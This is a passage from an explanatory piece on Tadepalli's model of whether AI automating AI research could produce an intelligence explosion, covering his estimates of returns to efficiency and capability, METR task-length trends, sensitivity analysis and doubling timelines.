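Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability. His efficiency estimate is the 1.07 in the table of estimates, and his capability estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He bases the capability estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After three doublings, about 6% of that work would be left.

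The capability figure depends on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could work for days but failed because of poor judgement. If poor judgement is what holds AI back, task length may not measure AI capability very well.

When Tadepalli varied his inputs within their plausible ranges, both values of r were above 1 in 49% of cases. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experiment compute and the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to study. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. In the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth where it grew fastest.

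His central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1 that growth would look much the same for the first few years on either side of the threshold. In the simple model, with a first doubling of four months, ten doublings take 33 months if r is 1.07 and 47 months if it is 0.95, though only the first case would count as an explosion. Shortening the first doubling to one month would make a much bigger difference, reducing the totals to about 8 and 12 months.
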